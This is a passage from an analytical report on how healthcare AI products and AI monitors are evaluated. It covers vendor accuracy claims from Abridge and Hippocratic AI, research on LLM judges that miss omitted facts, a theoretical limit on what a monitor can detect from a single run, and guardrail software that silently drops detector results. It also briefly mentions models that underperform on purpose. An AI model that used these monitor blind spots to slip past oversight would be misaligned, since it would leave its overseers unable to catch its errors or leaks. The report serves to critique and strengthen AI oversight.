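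Outsiders have tested Abridge's notes, but apparently not its detector. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews two of these studies. In one, covering 710 emergency visits, Abridge's notes were about as good as those of human scribes for adults and worse for children. In the other, 18 emergency physicians tried both Abridge and a rival product, DAX, and DAX's notes scored higher on a standard quality scale (39 against 36.5). *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports what clinicians in six health systems said about their workload. All three studies could help a hospital judge whether the scribe is worth having, but its only source for the detector's 97% figure would still be Abridge.

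Abridge promoted the white paper to hospital executives and offered it through the trade publication *Becker's Hospital Review*. Within a week, HLTH, a health-industry events company, had repeated the comparison in *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025). That report mentions that the benchmark was internal, but not that it included altered claims.

It is unclear whether the 97% figure won Abridge any customers. More than 150 health systems were already using Abridge when the white paper came out, so they can't have chosen it because of that figure. A year later the number had passed 300, according to *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026). Some of the newer customers may have read the white paper, but no public contract or statement from a hospital seems to cite it. Pennic's article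 is about a newer Abridge product that gives clinicians decision support from the patient's chart. Even a flawless test on claims in notes would be weak evidence for that use.

### Hippocratic AI's supervisor models

Hippocratic AI built its system, Polaris, so that some models check another. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the company, describes a main language model that talks to the patient and several specialist models that support it. One specialist compares the dose a patient reports taking with the prescribed dose and passes the result to the main model. Others deal with lab results, diet and whether to bring in a human. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes more than thirty supervisor models, some of which can pause the system for a check before a sensitive action.

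For the 2024 preprint, the company recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians to pose as patients and rate the calls. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris did about as well as human nurses overall on measures including medical safety and bedside manner. Clinicians are more likely than other callers to recognise bad advice, but using them may also have made the calls easier. The preprint mentions that patients often mispronounce drug names and confuse ones that sound alike, and a nurse playing a patient has to remember to make these mistakes.

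A second preprint followed in March 2025. Hippocratic AI's chief medical officer summarises it for the company in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025). This time 6,234 clinicians made 307,038 test calls across four versions of the system. When a call raised a concern, the company's nurses reviewed it, and physicians settled the cases that needed a further opinion. The table shows the figures from Bhimani's summary and the company's current figures, from its *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*.

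| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80% | not given | not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Polaris 6.0 | 99.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The summary describes severe harm as "eliminated", but the rate of severe concerns rose from version 1.0 to version 2.0, even though version 2.0 gave correct advice more often. The headline accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the errors that matter most. By the time version 3.0 came out, the company had made more than 1.85 million calls to real patients with the two earlier versions.

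A reported error rate of 0.00% also doesn't mean there were no errors. Because the figure is rounded to two decimal places, the unrounded rate could be anything below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A test call also adds to the error count only if somebody notices the error. A nurse who is playing a patient, keeping up a conversation and judging the answers at the same time will miss some, and later reviewers see only flagged calls.

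A more basic problem with using these figures as evidence for oversight is that they describe the whole system, and the supervisors are only part of it. Accuracy rose from about 80% to 96.79% with the first version of Polaris, but the company had also changed things other than the supervision. To find out what the supervisors contribute, one could run the same calls with them switched off, or plant errors in the main model's answers and count how many they catch. The 2024 preprint does test the specialists separately, and they beat GPT-4 on their tasks, but that is still a comparison with another model. Hippocratic AI says its current benchmarks for individual tasks use about 160 cases on average, with larger sets for safety. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 160 cases is consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%.

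Hippocratic AI's marketing has gradually turned results from test calls into statements about patients. Its March 2025 press release for version 3.0 gave the number of test calls along with the 99.38% accuracy, and its current home page still shows 99.90% next to a count of 775,000 test calls. But a later press release credits the system with over 180 million interactions with patients, at "a clinical accuracy rate of 99.90%". Version 6.0 scored the same figure with clinicians playing patients, but a reader would naturally take it as the accuracy of the 180 million interactions. Earlier versions with lower scores handled some of the real calls.

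Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* says that more than 200 million live interactions "confirm that field performance matches simulated safety testing". That would be valuable evidence if the company showed how it checked those interactions, since there are too many to review by hand. If it relied on its own automatic monitors, the finding depends on how many errors those monitors miss.

Hippocratic AI itself is the clearest case of someone relying on these results. Bhimani credits the testing programme with allowing more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". A human nurse can still take over, but often only if the software detects that one is needed. A call that should have gone to a nurse and didn't would look much like any other completed call.

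Evidence that hospitals relied on the figures is weaker. The press release that gives the 99.90% figure quotes Oliver Rhine, chief strategy officer of Cincinnati Children's hospital, who says of safety, "that is why we work with Hippocratic AI". He gives safety as the hospital's reason for buying, but in the vendor's own announcement and without naming a test. HIT Consultant's coverage of another partnership, with the health system UH, lists the clinicians' evaluations and the Polaris design as grounds for confidence, but it is not clear whether UH examined either.

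WellSpan Health, by contrast, has adopted a Hippocratic agent without any documented reliance on the accuracy claim. *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WellSpan uses the agent for more than 160,000 calls a month and agreed in July 2026 to expand the arrangement. The calls concern appointments and online access, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone. WellSpan may have liked the results of its own use, which would be a better reason than a preprint. Hippocratic's AWS Marketplace listing also includes "numerous health systems" among its investors, without naming them, so praise from a health system does not always come from a disinterested customer.

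### What AI developers promise and admit

Large AI developers mostly build monitors for their own use, so there is no buyer to ask for the test results. The closest they come to a public commitment is a frontier safety framework, a policy on how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

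The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The criteria include paired thresholds. If a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a given level of measured effectiveness. For a monitor, that could mean catching a stated share of attempts to get help with a weapon. The median score for risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards, was 21%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards but seldom specified them in advance.

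Independent checking was weaker still. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Since then, Anthropic (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026) and OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026) have announced outside assessors with access to their work.

Low scores don't prove the monitors are bad, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company might test its monitors thoroughly without saying so there. Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that promised a specific catch rate would take a risk that vaguer competitors avoid.

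Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and some of its tools translate this activity into text. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An admittedly unreliable monitor is still worth running if it catches some problems that other safeguards miss, as long as nobody relaxes those safeguards because of it. But admitting that the monitor is unreliable does not show how much it misses, or whether it misses the same problems as the other safeguards. Someone deciding how far to trust those safeguards would want to know both.

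### The case for and against preprints

Hippocratic AI put its results in preprints, and one good argument for doing so is speed. Antonissen and colleagues stopped collecting papers in March 2023 and published their review 28 months later, in July 2025. If the first Polaris preprint had taken that long to reach a journal, it would have appeared in July 2026, several versions later and too late to help a hospital choosing a product. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar point about trials, which can finish after the version they tested has gone out of use.

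Preprints are also more open than most of the alternatives. The abstract of the company's own preprint reports the rise in severe concerns between versions 1.0 and 2.0, which the press releases omit. A company can replace a web page overnight, but preprint servers date each version of a paper and normally keep the old ones. Critics can respond before a hospital signs a contract, and a wider group of readers may catch errors that two or three referees would miss.

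Readers can question the design of Hippocratic's test calls, but they cannot repeat the calls without access to the system. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes the same obstacle for scribes, whose safety is hard to validate independently because the models are proprietary. A preprint opens a study to early criticism, but that is worth much less when the cases, labels and product are all private.

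The preprint label also tends to be left out. Bhimani's summary links to the medRxiv preprint as the "Full Published Paper", although medRxiv does not certify the findings of the papers it posts. A busy purchasing committee could easily take "published" to mean that independent experts had reviewed the work.

Preprint servers cannot take over the job of checking accuracy claims. arXiv, which hosts both of the Hippocratic papers on supervisor models, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), describes the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap may help moderators, but it doesn't test accuracy claims, and vendors rarely need to post more than two papers a month.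 Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as *Times Higher Education* reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

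## Independent tests of AI monitors

Researchers have used cases with known answers to test many AI systems that monitor other AI, but they have seldom tested the commercial products that hospitals buy. They usually test LLM judges they set up themselves. The results show what this kind of monitor tends to catch and miss, but they can't confirm or refute a figure such as Abridge's 97%.

### Errors in medical notes

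*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison on medical notes. Fox works at Composo, which evaluates AI systems, so the team has a commercial interest in the subject. But the team released its test notes, prompts and judgements, and reports that Composo's own judge also did badly.

The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy leaves out a fact established in the consultation, and in 202 it contains an added or altered statement. The correct answers come from the consultation transcripts. AI models extracted the facts, other models audited them, and a physician on the team checked a sample. The researchers could not use the clinician-written notes that accompany public collections of consultations, because all 98 that they audited had at least one material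 discrepancy with their transcripts.

They then tested eight judge designs on one GPT model, varying whether the judge looked for missing facts as well as false ones, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When the judges scored both versions of a note, random guessing would have ranked the flawed one lower in 50% of pairs. The judges did so in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% when it was a missing fact.

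A hospital has only one version of each note, so it needs to know what share of bad notes and what share of good notes a judge flags. The table gives both rates for missing facts.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flags | Clean notes that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that scores the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no judge, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
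| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

When a judge is asked whether anything is missing, there is no text in the note it can cite as the error. The two methods at the bottom of the table do better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note, but they still miss well over half of the flawed notes. The single prompt was also allowed more reasoning than the eight designs. Under their limits, it correctly ranked only 55% of the pairs with missing facts, so some of its success comes from the extra reasoning. The choice of model also matters. A Gemini model with one of the original prompts flagged about 20% of notes with missing facts and fewer than 4% of clean ones.

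Fox and colleagues could check their result for false statements against labels from physicians unconnected to the study. They used MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain one wrong statement or none. On 300 of these texts, the best of the eight designs caught 51.3% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. It had no transcript to compare the texts with, so a detector that has one might do better.

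The researchers also tested a different prompt on these texts. When they asked the judge to check for completeness as well, it caught 96.8% of the errors instead of 87.8%, but its false alarm rate rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUROC stayed at about 0.8, so the judge was flagging more texts but was no better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared judges with clinicians on whether chatbots' medical answers were complete. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges call more answers incomplete, but the AUROC never rose above 0.66.

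Narrower questions help with other kinds of error too. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, tested judges for Suki AI, a company that sells an AI scribe. Clinicians often complain that information turns up in the wrong section of a note. When the team asked one broad question about this, the judge caught every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. When they asked a separate question for each pair of sections, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) rose from 0.30 to 0.72.

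Comparisons with human reviewers show that judges can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the task:

- In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge looked for sensitive diagnoses in 300 AI-written texts. A human who had not seen its verdicts found that 19 of its 51 positive ones were wrong, but that it had missed nothing.
- In *CLExEval* (2026), which tested judges on clinical reasoning, even the strictest judge approved nearly half of the answers that human reviewers had agreed were failures.
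- In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a judge put the rate of unsupported claims in notes from 100 consultations at 35.2%, against 10.4% for human annotators. It had counted ordinary medical paraphrases as errors, such as "postprandial pain" for pain after eating. With better criteria its rate fell to 9.1%, but a similar average doesn't prove that it objected to the same sentences as the humans.

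### Failures that one run cannot reveal

A judge can easily miss that a fact has been left out, even when the transcript contains it. Some other failures can't be detected from anything the monitor receives. Suppose a company runs one AI assistant for many customers, and a customer asks which delivery address the company holds. If the assistant gives someone else's address, it has leaked private data, but a monitor that reads only this conversation can't tell whose address it is.

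Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out the best that any such monitor could do. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of what the monitor sees in safe runs, P₁ the same for unsafe runs, and A the set of runs that the monitor approves. Its specificity is P₀(A) and its sensitivity is 1 − P₁(A), so

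balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of runs. The last bracket can't exceed it, and therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

If safe and unsafe runs look exactly alike, TV is 0 and no monitor can score above 50%. At a TV of 0.5 the limit is 75%, and at a TV of 1, when the runs never look alike, a perfect monitor is possible. The inequality is a classical result in statistics, and Xu's contribution is to use it to measure how much of the available signal real monitors pick up.

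That requires runs whose TV is known. Xu took 40 kinds of personal information and listed four interchangeable values for each. For each run, a program drew two values at random and assigned one to the customer and the other to somebody else by coin toss. Each value was as likely to appear in a safe run as in a leak, so TV was 0. Xu then replaced some of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, which raised TV to the share replaced.

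Nine LLMs served as monitors, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At a TV of 1, where every leak was an obvious mismatch, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that kind of information scored 100%.

The program had the lists and the LLMs did not, but nobody needs a list of addresses to see that a blood group isn't an address. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0 the same instruction made no difference, as the bound requires. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the models not knowing what to check, although Xu can't explain the remaining 16 points.

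The monitor needs more evidence to catch leaks that look exactly like safe answers. One option is to change the other customer's data and run the request again. If the answer changes, it depended on data it should not have used. Xu tried this with and without a rule requiring the monitor to compare the two answers and block them if they differed.

| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
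|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help the models, because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Xu also let them answer that they could not verify a case. They chose this answer only 12.6% of the time on cases that nobody could have decided from one run. One model approved 98% of the leaks, while another blocked 81% of the safe answers.

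A real second run also has drawbacks, because an AI system rarely words an answer the same way twice. Monitors that compared only the requested item flagged 0.9% of safe runs but caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Those that compared everything caught 90.4% of such leaks but also flagged 75.7% of safe runs.

A monitor's success on one kind of failure also poorly predicted its success on another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. With two runs and the rule, the monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

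The bound will hold for any future model, but the 60.9% figure may not. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier. One added instruction closed most of the gap, so another prompt might have produced quite different scores. The conversations were artificial, although a version using the output of a real bug in server software gave similar results. Xu suggests that the bound matters for models that deliberately underperform in tests, but did not test that case.

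### Why agreement is not correctness

In an earlier version of Xu's benchmark, the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs of values that had a natural order. A fair coin would give a result that lopsided about 3 times in 100,000. So a monitor could beat chance just by flagging large values. Xu had written the pairs by hand, and two leading LLM judges had approved all 40 as impossible to tell apart from a single run. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. Models given the customer's true value but no rule scored 68.2% after the correction, down from 90%.

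The two judges agreed on every pair, and both were wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found shared mistakes when it compared four judges with human labels on whether a model's output was harmful. The outputs came from prompts designed to make four AI models misbehave. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. For some types of request, they were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Averaging their scores did not help much.

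Those results come from an unusually hard sample. To save on labelling, the researchers asked people to label only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That initial judge had therefore misclassified every harmless output in the sample, and the sample excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges would probably do much better on ordinary output. The study also can't show how many harmful outputs the initial judge missed.

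Consistency does not make an LLM judge safer to rely on. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges on three public benchmarks, mostly by asking them to choose the better of two answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent when it was asked the same question again. But when the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it repeated the same bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when a judge with no position bias would choose it 50% of the time.

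Even agreement with people can mislead, because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, which records which chatbot answers people prefer, Norman and colleagues' judges matched the human choice 79 to 85% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation, can't fully explain this gap. If chance agreement is about one third, as they say, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but the kappa probably includes them, so the judges' handling of ties may account for much of the gap.

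A medical example shows more clearly how high overall agreement can hide missed failures. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested judges on 6,853 cases where physicians had decided whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the physicians 85.2% of the time but catch no failures. The judge the team chose agreed with them 81.6% of the time and caught 67.9% of the failures. GPT-5 agreed only 71.8% of the time but caught 81.9% of the failures. It also wrongly failed 30% of the good answers, compared with 16% for the chosen judge.

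The human labels may not measure what they are supposed to, either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that methods that cannot detect the quality being labeled could reproduce 55 to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. A judge might get much of its score the same way.

### Where monitors do well

Some LLM judges come close to expert performance. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), a GPT-4.1 judge matched the physicians' decisions on 189 of 197 test items (95.9%). A GPT-4o judge matched them on 186 of 200 possible privacy breaches (93.0%), while a simple program with no LLM got 81% right. The physicians had nearly always agreed with each other on both tasks, which suggests that the right answers were fairly clear. A detector of unsupported claims was right 81.9% of the time.

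Recent models also do well on questions with an objectively correct answer. On JudgeBench, which has 350 such questions on subjects like mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the answer key 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 66.7%. Older results may therefore understate how well a good judge can now do on this kind of question. But a high rank on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

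Detectors of unsupported claims can also reach high catch rates. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that sets alarm thresholds for AI-written medical summaries. The system flagged 81 to 100% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as unsupported, depending on the document type and the clinician. However, the test covered only 46 documents, and 29 of them were also used to set the thresholds.

Monitors seem to do best when they have a specific question and the evidence to answer it. Xu's monitors got everything right once they had the customer's true value and a rule for using it. In such cases a simple program may do the job as well as an LLM, and for less money. LLMs are most attractive for vaguer questions, such as whether a note leaves out anything important, but they have done worst on those.

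### When the software drops a detector's result

A detector can work correctly and still offer no protection if the surrounding software doesn't act on its results. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced such a case in NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for adding guardrails to AI applications. One of the toolkit's detectors searches a model's output for forbidden text patterns. In the faulty version, the detector correctly reported a match, but the software didn't use that report when deciding whether to block the output, so the output went through. Developers later fixed this, and the repaired version blocked the same text. Both versions would have passed a benchmark that tested only the detector.

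Liao confirmed 18 failures of this general kind across 11 projects by running the software from before and after a public fix. In 14 of them, the fault affected an action such as blocking an output or stopping an AI agent from using a tool. In the other four, it affected the evidence that reached an evaluator, a safety prompt or a log. Sometimes the detector's result was lost, as in NeMo. In other cases, the monitor read the wrong part of the data or did not yet inspect a new type of input that developers had added.

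Liao proposes catching these faults with canary contracts, a type of regression test, which checks that a software change has not broken something. The developer chooses a harmless marker that the monitor should react to, such as a fake password, and places it only in the part of the system that changed. If the marker also appeared elsewhere, another route might trigger the alarm and hide the fault. The test then checks separately whether the marker reaches the monitor and whether the right action follows.

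Both checks are necessary. When Liao compared types of test on five of the cases, ordinary tests of whether the application worked found nothing wrong with any of the faulty versions. A test of whether the marker reached the monitor would still have missed the NeMo fault, because the marker did reach the detector.

The 18 cases do not show how common the problem is, because Liao searched for repairs that seemed relevant. A random batch of 55 software changes contained no confirmed case, and a later search of 300 recent changes had confirmed one case, with three still under examination. But this method finds only faults that somebody has noticed and fixed. A hospital could run a similar test on its own system by sending a known error through it after each update and checking whether the alarm reaches the right person.

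### What a test set leaves out

Most test sets contain far more errors than ordinary work does, so a monitor's alarms will be correct less often in use than in testing. If 300 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lack an important fact, the single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested will flag about 111 of those and 43 others, so 72% of its alarms will be correct. If only 50 notes lack one, it will flag 18 of those and 59 others, and only 24% of its alarms will be correct. The clinic can't learn from the test how many of its own notes lack an important fact.

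Real errors can also be much harder to catch than planted ones. In Suki's tests, the judges caught a median of 95% of planted errors. Gupta and colleagues also compared the judges' flags with the misplaced information that clinicians had marked themselves. The judges had found only 13% of it, and only 24% of their flags were correct. Clinicians often objected to something subtler than a sentence in the wrong section. A test can also understate a monitor's accuracy. The public notes in which the team planted errors were supposed to be correct, but clinicians found unsupported statements in 32 of the 40. Anyone who treats such notes as error-free will count some correct flags as false alarms.

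Alarm thresholds may not carry over to real notes either. Fox and colleagues ran their judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes and found that none of the thresholds set on the benchmark still worked. After they reset its threshold, the single prompt again caught more than the best of the original eight designs, with half as many false alarms. A hospital would need its own checked notes to make that adjustment. Good scores on public test sets may also reflect earlier exposure to them. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to a well-known coding benchmark cut the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%, possibly because developers had tuned the models to the original version.

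These tests also end once the monitor raises a flag, before any clinician decides what to do about it. Checking each fact separately catches fewer flawed notes than using a single prompt, but it names the missing fact and grades how serious the omission is. A busy doctor might act on that detail and ignore a vaguer warning, so the method that catches fewer flawed notes could still lead to more corrections. Testing this would require observing doctors as they use both methods.

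## How tools performed once hospitals were using them

Sepsis alerts have a longer public record than most oversight tools, and researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model more than most. It monitors patients rather than other AI systems, so its history is better evidence about how hospitals come to rely on a tool than about how well one AI system can check another. Two other tools make useful comparisons. TREWS is also a sepsis alert, but its developers studied what happened to patients when staff responded to it. AI Consult is an LLM that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya, and researchers have tested it in a randomised trial.

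### How the Epic Sepsis Model spread

Epic Systems sells software for electronic patient records, and by 2021 about 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it. Epic built its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record, such as vital signs, lab results and medications, and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting the original data too closely. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

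Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Researchers had already developed many such models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Healthcare Innovation reported that vendors of electronic health records had more success because they could put a warning directly into the software clinicians already used. Epic told customers that its model was highly accurate, and hundreds of US hospitals had it before any large independent validation appeared. One was the University of Michigan's health system, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee on machine learning.

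In April 2020, more than a year before the University of Michigan published its validation, its hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. The hospital's first COVID-19 patient had arrived a few weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert each day, and three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Staff had 43% more alerts to deal with, even though there were fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the researchers did not measure how many alerts were correct.

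### The 2021 validation

In June 2021, Singh and other Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, with sepsis in 7% of stays. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own material. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6. The totals for sepsis, alerts and missed cases come from the study's abstract, and the other numbers were calculated from them by subtraction.

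| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients at every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to assess 109.

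Many of the correct alerts would have made little difference. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. About 680 of the 1,709 patients it missed, or roughly 40%, had not received them by then either. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors treated late.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

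Epic's argument about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also caught fewer cases than the 33% the model did catch. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, since faster treatment might have saved some of their lives. But staff would have had to find them among 6,971 flagged stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients.

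### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic counted hospital stays billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies, which combine clinical signs of infection or inflammation with signs of failing organs. Singh, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

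No single test can establish who has sepsis, so both definitions are debatable. But Epic's definition sets the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician acts, so a model can do well under it by predicting what clinicians already know.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters by scoring the same model on three sets of predictions. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

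| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last set, the share of alerts that were correct was about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis. The cut-off often mattered, because in 85% of sepsis stays clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Early predictions also draw on less data, so the model's use of clinicians' suspicions may not explain the whole drop. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published studies of the same model's positive impact in clinical use.

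Even the stricter definitions may put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used consensus definition. An alert two hours before that point would count as early in a validation that used this definition, but it would come about five hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

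Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but sepsis is also rarer there, which tends to raise the share of false alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it did not do well either.

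### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic used the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes to identify sepsis when developing the model, and hospitals can now retrain it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers who later tested the model cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as their source for those figures.

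By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Each health system had retrained the model. For the comparison, the researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

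| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But a hospital can't rely on another hospital's figures. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarest, yet its alerts there were correct less often than in Oregon. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

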